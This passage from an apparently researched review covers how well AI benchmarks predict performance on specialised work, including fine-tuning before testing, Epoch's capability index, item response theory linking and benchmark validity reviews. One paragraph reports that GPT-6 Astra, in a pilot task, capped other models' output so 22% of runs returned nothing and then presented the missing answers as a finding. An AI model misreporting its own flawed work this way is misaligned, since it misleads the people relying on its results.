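For models as released, a medical test agreed slightly better with tests of science or common sense than with the other medical test. There was only one pair of medical tests, so the small difference may be chance, but a hospital still can't assume that a medical benchmark will predict its own results better than a general one. The two mathematics tests agreed even less, with a τ of 0.55, though this rose to 0.84 after fine-tuning.

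Question-answering tests and two medical tests rank about 90% of pairs of fine-tuned models in the same order. But both medical tests consist of exam questions, so this agreement is not evidence about clinical work such as summarising a patient's record.

### One factor behind most of the scores

Zhang and colleagues also asked how many separate abilities it would take to explain the table of scores. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. Under direct evaluation, the first component accounted for 70% of the variation and the second for 13%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 86% and 7%. Among the Qwen models alone, the first component's share rose from 74% to 93%.

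If one component explained everything, the score of model $j$ on test $i$ would be

$$s_{ij}=\mu_i+a_i\theta_j,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average score on the test, $\theta_j$ is the model's general strength, and $a_i$ is how strongly the test responds to that strength. As long as every $a_i$ is positive, all tests then rank the models in the same order. The trade-off between diversity and stability would disappear, because there would be no diversity. The fine-tuned models come close to this case, and their general strength rises with the amount of computing that went into their original training.

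To check whether the fine-tuning had created this agreement rather than revealed it, the team measured the models' perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. They used text from Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and scientific preprints, all from 2025 and newer than any of the models.

For base models, which have mostly learned to predict text, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (average τ of 0.78), so the order existed before the fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, the average τ was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues expected this, since instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark results while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. But the check therefore offers much weaker support for instruction-tuned models, which are the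 kind that most people use.

### How much of the disagreement is uneven preparation

Fine-tuning cut the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders from about 24% to 12%. By this measure, uneven preparation accounts for roughly half of the disagreement. The experiment doesn't separate different kinds of preparation, such as knowledge of the subject and familiarity with the answer format. The team suggests that the remaining disagreement may come from incomplete fine-tuning or noise. Some of it could also reflect real differences in what the models are good at.

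GLUE offers some indirect support. Seven of the study's nine language-understanding tests come from this suite, whose tasks largely agreed on model rankings in Zhang and Hardt's earlier analysis. Developers usually trained their models on each task's examples before submitting them to GLUE's leaderboard, so those models had already had roughly the same preparation.

The choice of benchmarks may make the method look better than it is. The team began with 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training examples. They dropped seven of the nine in which models write out their answers, because these take a lot of computing and are too hard for small models. They dropped six others because fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. The remaining 24 are therefore benchmarks on which fine-tuning tends to work.

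The method measures a model's potential, meaning how well it could do after further training. This is the right measure for a company that plans to fine-tune an open model on its own documents. But a law firm that uses a commercial model as released needs to know how well it performs now. If the developer has already trained the model on contract review, the firm benefits, and a method that cancels out that training would hide the advantage. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct evaluation remains the way to judge whether a model is ready to use.

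They give three reasons why a buyer should not simply pick a benchmark close to the intended use:

- Benchmarks that claim to test the same skill often contradict each other.
- No benchmark matches an application exactly, so the buyer has to generalise anyway.
- Companies often adapt models before using them, which makes potential the relevant measure.

The first two are good reasons to distrust a published domain-specific benchmark, but weaker reasons to distrust a test that a firm builds from its own files. The third depends on how the model is adapted. Malik and colleagues built checking software around GPT-4.1 that improved its results without further training, and train-before-test would not capture such a gain.

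There are also practical obstacles. Zhang and colleagues blame some commercial providers for not making it easy to fine-tune their models. Many newer benchmarks come without training data. Local tests are often too small. *PolicyGuard*, for example, has 475 verdicts in total, fewer than half the training examples the study required. The problem is worse for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, because few employers have a thousand solved examples of a task such as planning a research project.

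Fine-tuning every model also takes more resources than testing it directly. The team replies that fewer benchmarks would be needed after fine-tuning, because a ranking from one would hold on the others. This would suit a decentralised system in which each member can run only a few tests, if the members could fine-tune the models they compare.

### High agreement overall and none at the top

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate highly across many models even when one benchmark is useless for predicting how the best few will rank on the other. In this invented example, eight models are scored on a general test and a local one.

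| Model | General test | Local test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 |
| B | 89 | 80 |
| C | 88 | 82 |
| D | 70 | 63 |
| E | 55 | 48 |
| F | 40 | 35 |
| G | 25 | 20 |
| H | 10 | 6 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.998, which is almost perfect. Yet the top three models are in reverse order on the local test, so a buyer who chose the leader on the general test would get the worst of the three. Only 3 of the 28 pairs change order, so Kendall's τ is 0.79, slightly higher than the average that Zhang and colleagues obtained after fine-tuning.

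The correlation is high because the models differ so much in general strength. Suppose that a model's local score is the sum of its general strength and an unrelated advantage or disadvantage on the local task. If general strength has a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$ among the models compared, and the local part has a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, the correlation between general strength and the local score is

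$$r=\frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

With $\sigma_g=15$ points and $\sigma_e=4$, $r$ is 0.97. Among a few leading models whose general strength varies by only 1 point, the same local differences lower $r$ to 0.24. The general test is just as accurate, but the models are too similar for it to separate them.

In the train-before-test study, the largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so many of the pairs on which benchmarks agree are easy comparisons, such as a 2019 GPT-2 against a Qwen2.5. Looking only at the Qwen family doesn't remove the problem, because its models range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The single dominant factor may also partly reflect this range of sizes. Buyers usually choose among a few of the strongest models, and the study tested none of the large commercial ones.

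### The leading models on specialised work

Evidence about the strongest models comes from comparisons of a few systems at a time, too few to yield meaningful correlations. Epoch AI's merged index of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has a general version and versions for particular fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a general score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software-engineering version, so a software company that relied on the general index would have picked the model that scored lower in its own field.

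Such small gaps could be noise, but a similar pattern appeared in a separate test of OpenAI's next flagship. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis built with 14 specialised data suppliers. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but the team rated it as bad at software engineering. With about 19 tasks per field on average, GDPx can detect a clear weakness but not a difference of a few points.

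General and specialised rankings sometimes agree at the top. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tie on both the general index, at 169 each, and its cybersecurity version, at 171 each. They warn that some of the cybersecurity scores are based on only a few tests.

Epoch AI has also compared its index with a narrower test based on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

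Epoch used a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and scored each model by the share its work met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65%, although GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the general index at the time.

The opposite happened in November, when Epoch tested six models, including the successors to those two. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the general index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but no model met the standard for employees on any task, which neither the general index nor the ranking on Epoch's tasks could have shown.

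People marked the work by hand in November, and the October failures suggest why an automatic check would not be enough. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, drew a chart too crowded to make its point, while a human designer's version was simple. A program could confirm that the experiment ran and that the chart contained the right data, but it takes someone who knows the work to judge whether the finding made sense or whether a reader would understand the chart.

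Using another model as the marker would introduce a bias. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Hardt makes the same point about model judges in general, and adds that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

Hand marking is slow, and the result depends on the standards of one employer, in this case Epoch, a small research group. A hospital or a bank might care about different requirements. The percentage of rubric items met is also hard to interpret, because the items a model meets may be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% does not mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. All of the October results would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted them.

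The tasks also change. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test focused on work that models can't yet do, but makes scores from different rounds harder to compare. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% in November, the same as its predecessor in October. The equal scores would mean no progress only if the tasks and the marking had stayed the same.

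The small number of tasks limits how much can be concluded from the 17-point gap. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the average difference over $n$ tasks is $s/\sqrt{n}$. If $s$ were 25 points, the standard error over October's 11 tasks would be about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would be a little more than twice that, which would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference. If $s$ were 35, the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors and could more easily be luck. Tasks in the same area probably also resemble each other, so the 11 tasks may provide less information than the 11 independent tasks assumed in the formula.

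Smaller gaps would take far more tasks to detect. With $s$ at 25, an employer would need about 100 tasks for a five-point difference between two models to reach twice its standard error. Few employers could write and mark that many alone, but several in the same field could pool their tasks if their work and standards were similar enough.

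## Experiments in placing separate tests on one scale

Employers who pool their tasks will often have tested different models, so their scores can't be compared directly. A model that scores 73% at one clinic may be better or worse than a model that scores 80% at another, depending on whose questions are harder. Examiners face the same problem when students sit different exams. They solve it by giving the exams something in common, so they can work out how much harder one is than the other.

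### One shared model as a link

The method comes from item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together from right and wrong answers. The probability that an AI model answers an item correctly is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, and a model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. As Ai2's *Fluid Benchmarking* explains, $a$ is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, $a$ is the same for every item. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) uses this version to estimate models' performance from fewer questions.

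Rearranging the formula gives the gap between ability and difficulty:

$$\theta-b=\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If $a$ is 1, a success rate of 50% means a gap of 0, 73% means a gap of 1, and 88% means a gap of 2.

Suppose that a clinic has a confidential test, and that there is also a public set of anchor items, all of difficulty 0.

| | Anchor items | Clinic's items |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 50% |
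| Model Y | Not tested | 73% |

Model X solves 73% of the anchor items, so its ability is about 1. It solves half of the clinic's items, so their difficulty is also about 1. Model Y solves 73% of the clinic's items, which puts its ability 1 above their difficulty, at about 2. Y should therefore solve about 88% of the anchor items, although it has not been tested on them.

Each step adds sampling error. If each of the three percentages comes from 100 items, the 95% range for Y's predicted score runs from about 78% to 94%.

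In this example, a shared model links the two tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes the same kind of link on a larger scale. The researchers split a large collection of items into subsets of at least 100 and analysed each subset separately, using the same group of models throughout. Shared models suit confidential tests because the clinic doesn't have to give its questions to anyone else who runs a test. If several clinics instead included the same anchor items in their tests, they would not need to test the same models.

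The prediction for Y depends on one ability explaining the results on both tests. Suppose instead that clinical skill is separate, and that X has a general ability of 1 but a clinical ability of 0. The clinic's items then have a difficulty of 0 on the clinical scale, and Y's clinical ability is 1. Y's general ability could be anything. If it is 0, Y will solve 50% of the anchor items instead of 88%. All three percentages in the table are the same under both accounts, so the clinic can't tell which is right.

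A second shared model could expose the problem. If model Z also solves 73% of the anchor items but only 27% of the clinic's, its results put the difficulty of the clinic's test at 2, while X's results put it at 1. If the two estimates differ by more than chance can explain, the tests measure different things.

Contamination of the anchor items can mislead the clinic in a similar way. If X scored 73% only because it had trained on those items, and its real ability is 0, then the clinic's items have a difficulty of 0 and Y's ability is 1, so X's training data would have led the clinic to overrate Y.

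### Linking whole benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the formula to whole benchmarks. They treated each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty and discrimination (which they call slope), and used the model's score in place of the probability of a correct answer. Their data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Most of the table was therefore empty, as it would be if many hospitals and law firms each tested a few models.

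The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. It has no natural unit either. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Choosing a different reference benchmark made little difference to the results.

To check the predictions, the researchers repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores and estimated them from the rest. The method explained 86% of the variation, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 27 points for always guessing the average score. The estimates are therefore accurate enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one on a test that neither has taken, but not to reliably separate leading models whose scores differ by a few points.

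Some of the errors formed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An earlier analysis of almost the same data had found a second factor behind the scores, named "Claudiness", which combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Well-known public benchmarks can therefore measure separate skills, as the clinic's test does.

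Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had trained their models to do well on particular tests. They estimated the models' abilities twice, first from recent benchmarks that major developers report, then from recent benchmarks that those developers don't report. The first estimate was 0.12 units higher, a difference that could be due to chance. For comparison, the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year.

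The Epoch Capabilities Index, the general score used in several comparisons in the previous section, grew out of this work. It now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives a 90% uncertainty interval for every other model.

The same page shows why a test's slope matters. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to 145 and worse at separating models far above or below it. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* points out that mixing easy and hard questions widens a test's useful range, but leaves fewer questions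 at each level, which makes the results noisier.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes single-field versions of the index. Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' abilities using only that field's tests. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. A clinic could use a score like this because it shows a model's strength in one field on a scale that people outside the field know.

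However, a field's tests must first be on the scale. The general index included almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 and recalculate everything together before it could publish a cybersecurity version. The calculation also forces every field to improve at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can't show faster progress in mathematics than in software engineering.

Private tests can be hard to connect to the public scale even for an organisation with plenty of data. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe an internal version at Anthropic with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. This version has so few links to Epoch's public data that the internal and public scores aren't directly comparable.

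Links of this kind don't correct for differences in how people ran the tests. Llama-65b's MMLU score varied between harnesses, and with $a$ equal to 1, the formula would turn the gap between its highest and lowest scores into 0.6 units of ability. Epoch runs some tests itself but takes other results from public leaderboards and developers' reports, and uses a model's highest score when there are several.

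### Adding tests without moving the scale

Whenever Epoch adds data, it estimates everything again, so a model's score can shift slightly even if its own results haven't changed. In a decentralised system, one hospital's new test could therefore alter the figures that other hospitals had already published. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, avoid this with fixed parameter calibration, a standard technique in educational testing. It has four steps:

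1. A group of reference models answers the first benchmark, and the researchers estimate the difficulty and discrimination of its items.
2. They group similar items and choose the most typical item in each group as an anchor.
3. When a new benchmark arrives, they estimate the properties of its items while keeping those of all earlier anchors fixed, and then choose anchors from the new benchmark too.
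4. A new model answers only the anchors, and the researchers predict its score on every full benchmark.

The team tested this on existing results, adding benchmarks in random order to imitate a growing suite. One trial used 395 models and the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the other used 428 models and treated MMLU's 57 subjects as separate benchmarks. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The error stayed low as the suite grew and was close to the error from re-estimating everything each time.

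The anchors had to cover the full range of items. When the team instead chose the items with the highest discrimination, the predictions were much worse because those items were too similar.

Fixed calibration was modestly better than the much simpler method of averaging a model's results on random questions. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.94 with 100 anchors per benchmark, against 0.91 for averaging results on 100 random questions. On MMLU, both methods reached 0.98 with 100 questions per subject. Fixed calibration helped most when there were very few questions.

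In these trials, a new model answers anchors from every benchmark, including the one whose score the researchers want to predict. A small prediction error therefore means that 100 of a benchmark's questions can stand in for the whole, but not that public questions can replace a clinic's own. Using anchors also saves little if the clinic's test is short. A hundred anchors are less than 1% of MMLU but would be every question in its abstract algebra test.

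### Drawing a personal test from a shared pool

Anchors keep each benchmark separate. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) proposed merging the benchmarks into one pool of individual items, to which anyone could add questions or results. A biochemist could search for "immunology", and the software would rank the models on the relevant items alone.

The items in such a pool have different kinds of scores, so ONEBench turns the results on each item into a ranking of the models that answered it. It then combines the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\gamma_i$. The probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ on an item is

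$$\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}},\qquad \theta=\ln\gamma.$$

This is the item response formula with $a$ set to 1 and the item's difficulty replaced by a rival's ability. Zhang and Hardt treated disagreement between tests as a real difference, like that between voters in an election, whereas Ghosh and colleagues treat it as noise around a true order.

They tested the method on four existing leaderboards, comparing its rankings with those from average scores. Kendall's τ was 0.99 for the Open LLM Leaderboard and 0.88 for HELM, but only 0.64 for one of the two leaderboards for models that handle images. The rankings stayed stable when they deleted 95% of the results.

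That last finding is less reassuring for decentralised testing because the team chose the deletions at random, which leaves every model with a similar mix of items and rivals. In decentralised testing, the gaps would follow a pattern, since hospitals would mostly test leading models on medical items and software companies would test coding models on code.

To see whether personal tests are worthwhile, Ghosh and colleagues drew items on 40 topics and compared each topic's ranking with the overall one. As a control, they drew the same number of items at random.

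| Items drawn | τ with overall ranking, random items | τ with overall ranking, items on one topic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

When a topic ranking is based on 100 items, most of its difference from the overall ranking is due to chance, because a ranking based on 100 random items differs almost as much. With 1,000 items, a topic ranking reverses the overall order of about 8.5% of model pairs, compared with 3.5% for a random selection. Topic therefore does affect how models rank, but a user needs many items to detect the effect.

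Annotators who checked the search results found them fairly accurate. But the search finds items about a topic, and the language-model pool came from HELM, the Open LLM Leaderboard and a site where users vote on models' answers. A search for immunology will therefore find questions that mention immunology but may have little to do with designing an experiment. Plackett–Luce can also rank one model above another on each of two sets of items but below it when the sets are combined, although Ghosh and colleagues found that this was not a problem in practice.

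Later projects also work with single items, but most of them estimate the items' difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a system that chooses items to suit the model it is testing. Item response theory made its results more valid, and choosing items this way made them less noisy. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) tries to predict a model's results on questions it hasn't answered, including questions from a different kind of test, which the researchers describe as the harder case. If this worked well for clinical questions, a clinic could narrow down its candidate models before running any of them.

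Other researchers have dropped the assumption of a single ability. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimates abilities in several fields together, using the strong correlations between them. It still assumes that the items are sound and leaves flawed or ambiguous ones to future work. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) point out that it is hard to tell which competing method is best and propose judging them by how well they predict.

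### What single answers reveal

Most of these methods require data on which items each model got right, but evaluators often publish only the total score. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores partly for this reason. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, as it would in an equally weighted average.

In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should routinely publish results for every item. To show that this is feasible, they built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

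In one analysis, the team examined a test of simple deduction. A typical item gives two facts, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and the model must work out what Emily is afraid of. When the team grouped items by which models got them right, one group contained only items with the answer "sheep" and another almost only items with the answer "wolf". Items should not group by answer if the test measures only deduction, so the scores partly reflect which animal a model tends to name.

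On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the four main factors behind the results looked like kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and recall of facts, and did not match the school subjects. This interpretation is tentative because GPT-5 suggested the labels and the researchers revised them. If it is right, two medical questions may call on different abilities, so a clinic should not choose anchor items just because they come from a medical test.

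Jiang and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that publishing items will contaminate future models. They reply that evaluators could delay publication or restrict access, and that open records make contamination easier to detect. The second objection is the extra work. They reply that running a test already produces the responses, so the main task is converting them to a common format.

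A clinic could avoid much of the contamination risk by publishing only a table of right and wrong answers. The item response formula doesn't use the text of the questions, so the table would be enough to put the test on a common scale. But outsiders couldn't check what the test measures. In the deduction example, a table of marks would have shown the groups of items, but not that the answers explained the grouping.

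Item-level data alone doesn't put tests on one scale. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public repository of evaluation results and applies the Rasch version of the formula to three of the repository's datasets: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (198 items, 69 models); Wordle Arena, a word game (63 items, 46 models); and JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge answers (350 items, 55 models). The paper reports that the Wordle items were generally harder and more varied in difficulty.

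Each dataset was analysed separately, so each has its own zero point. Wordle items could look harder than GPQA items only because weaker models had attempted them. Comparing the two requires either assuming that both groups of models were equally able or analysing the datasets jointly, using models that took both tests.

### How much overlap is enough

The methods differ in how much the tests must have in common.

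| Method | What links the tests | Overlap | Abilities assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Models tested on several benchmarks | At least four benchmarks per model | One |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Models tested on several benchmarks | At least four scores between 10% and 90% per model | One |
| Habba and colleagues | Anchor items and reference models | About 25 to 100 reference models | Several |
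| ONEBench | Comparisons between models | A chain of comparisons connecting all models | One for each search |
| Batzner and colleagues | Nothing | None | One for each dataset |

Ho and colleagues got similar results when they required less overlap, but more models had implausibly high or low estimated abilities. Epoch ignores scores near 0% and 100% when counting a model's results, because they contain little information about ability. For the same reason, a new test's difficulty is uncertain if almost every model fails it. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

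In theory, a clinic needs only two shared models of different ability to calculate its test's two unknowns, difficulty and discrimination. A third allows a first check that the test measures the same ability. In practice, noise raises the number considerably. Habba and colleagues got unstable predictions with 25 reference models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and needed about 100, though 25 were enough on MMLU. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews related studies, which used from 38 models (to study medical knowledge) to more than 5,000 (to shorten six general benchmarks). *ContractEval*, by comparison, tested 19 models.

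Assuming that the tests all measure one ability reduces the overlap required, but it discards the information a local test is meant to provide. If a model is unusually good at clinical work, a one-ability method treats the extra skill as error or spreads it over the model's general score. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field.

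How often this matters depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI considers two explanations. Models may have a general ability, comparable to IQ in people, or developers may work on many fields at once, for instance by buying training data for each. A general ability would probably extend to a clinic's tasks. If the correlation comes from developers' separate efforts, it may not hold in fields that they neglect, and a specialised local test is likely to cover one of those fields.

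Habba and colleagues use a version of the formula with several abilities, in which anchor items give information only about the abilities they draw on. If clinical skill is a separate ability, general anchor items will not measure it, however many are used. Hospitals would do better to share a set of clinical anchor items and add enough general items to check how strongly the two abilities are correlated. They would also have to start by running dozens of models on the full tests. A group of hospitals could probably afford this, but a clinic choosing between three models could not.

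## Reviews of benchmark content and interviews with people who use the scores

The methods for putting tests on one scale take the items as given. If a clinic's questions have little to do with clinical work, a precise estimate of their difficulty won't help. Some researchers have therefore examined the content of benchmarks, and others have asked people what they do with the scores.

### The case against "general" benchmarks

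*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no dataset can measure general ability. Its title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms follow no system, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper compares this museum to benchmarks, mainly ImageNet and GLUE, which many researchers treated as measures of progress towards general visual and language understanding.

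The argument starts in the 1980s, when IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA promoted shared tests for speech recognition and machine translation. These were practical jobs, so researchers could check whether a test reflected the job. "Language understanding" is not a practical job, so researchers have nothing as definite to check a test against.

Raji and colleagues add that the builders of general benchmarks chose their tasks largely for convenience. GLUE's team informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and filtered them mainly on practical grounds, such as licences, awkward formats and whether models already did too well on the task. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that was built for another purpose.

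Every dataset also reflects a particular viewpoint. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues don't think more data would solve the problem. They also object to researchers chasing small improvements in benchmark scores and companies advertising them. In 2021, for instance, Microsoft called its model's above-human score on SuperGLUE a milestone towards general AI.

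They accept that such benchmarks are useful. They propose keeping benchmarks for well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities by other means, such as audits and error analysis.

The weakest part of this case is that every test is finite. Opinion polls are finite too, but 1,000 voters can represent a country because the pollster can draw them at random from a known population. No one has defined the population of language-understanding tasks, so no one can say what a sample of them represents. This is a stronger objection, but it also applies to a narrow test if its builders haven't defined the field.

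The best reply is that a broad test can rank models usefully without representing everything. In *Compass and certificate*, an essay from Stanford's AIMS lab, Koyejo cites a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed.

Koyejo acknowledges that this result is limited because the new pictures tested the same task as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues came closer to the disputed question by comparing different tasks, and found that two benchmarks typically agreed on about three-quarters of model pairs. A score on one task is therefore some evidence about performance on another, but far from a measure of general ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) similarly argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score measures at best performance on a specific dataset and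 problem, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions, which researchers should state.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark builders support such conclusions. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. In a check of 50 articles, GPT-4o mini had wrongly excluded one of the nine relevant ones.

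For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what ability the builders wanted to measure, how they chose items and marked answers, and what they concluded.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Builders define the ability they want to measure | 78.2% |
| Tasks are complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| At least some items come from an earlier benchmark | 42.6% |
| Builders chose all items from whatever data was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
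| Builders chose some items this way | 27.0% |
| Builders used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Builders give evidence that the test measures the intended ability | 53.4% |

About half of the definitions concern abilities whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. Using whatever data is available can also distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score therefore doesn't predict how a model will handle large numbers.

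The paper also reports that 31.2% of the benchmarks included a comparison with a more realistic setting, but in most of these cases the reviewer had judged the benchmark itself to be realistic. Only 23 benchmarks, about 5%, compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. Such a comparison is the most direct way to find out whether a score predicts performance in practice.

The percentages are approximate because most articles had only one main reviewer. When two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. A review like this can establish what benchmark builders did and reported, but not whether a benchmark with a vague definition ranks models wrongly.

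Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | The definition is clear, but the problems mix reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Arithmetic slips can look like poor reasoning; the builders gave their own model a calculator but did not make it part of the test |
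| Choose representative items | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results, but there are no reworded versions of questions |
| State the limits of reused data | All the items are new |
| Prepare for contamination | There is no held-back set, and models do much worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Compare models statistically | The sample is large, and the builders report variation over several runs |
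| Analyse errors | The builders did not do this |
| Justify the test's validity | The builders compare it with earlier mathematics sets but do not explain how it relates to logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, and that claims about logical reasoning need more support.

### Faults that narrow benchmarks share

The review classed 321 benchmarks as tests of a general capability and 118 as tests of a specific application. The percentages above combine the two kinds, so they give only minimum figures for the application tests. Fewer than 46 benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so even if all of these were application tests, at least 60% of application tests did not use such tasks. By the same reasoning, more than a third of application tests made no statistical comparison. The review may have missed some of the better application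 tests, however, because it left out specialist journals and conferences, where doctors or lawyers might publish.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) compares a benchmark made of medical licensing exam questions with the job of helping clinicians decide which tests to order. Medical experts wrote the questions, but each question supplies all the information needed, and the model answers once. Clinicians start with incomplete information and consult the model repeatedly as they learn more.

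Narrow tests can be contaminated too. *LiveMedBench* (Li, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical communities. Of 38 models, 84% did worse on cases from after their training cutoff. Li attributes this to contamination, but some newer cases may also require medical knowledge that didn't exist when the models were trained. In 35–48% of failures, the model's main problem was applying medical knowledge to the particular patient, which a test of factual recall would not have revealed.

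Scores can also be used to check validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria from psychology. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The two medical exams in the study by Zhang and colleagues did poorly on the second criterion because they agreed slightly better with science tests than with each other.

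### Finding what public tests leave out

A benchmark may be well made and still omit the part of a job that matters to a particular user. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, present a search tool that makes such gaps visible. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the software searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 suites in three steps:

1. A language model writes three sample test questions for the task, because these resemble benchmark items more closely than the user's description does.
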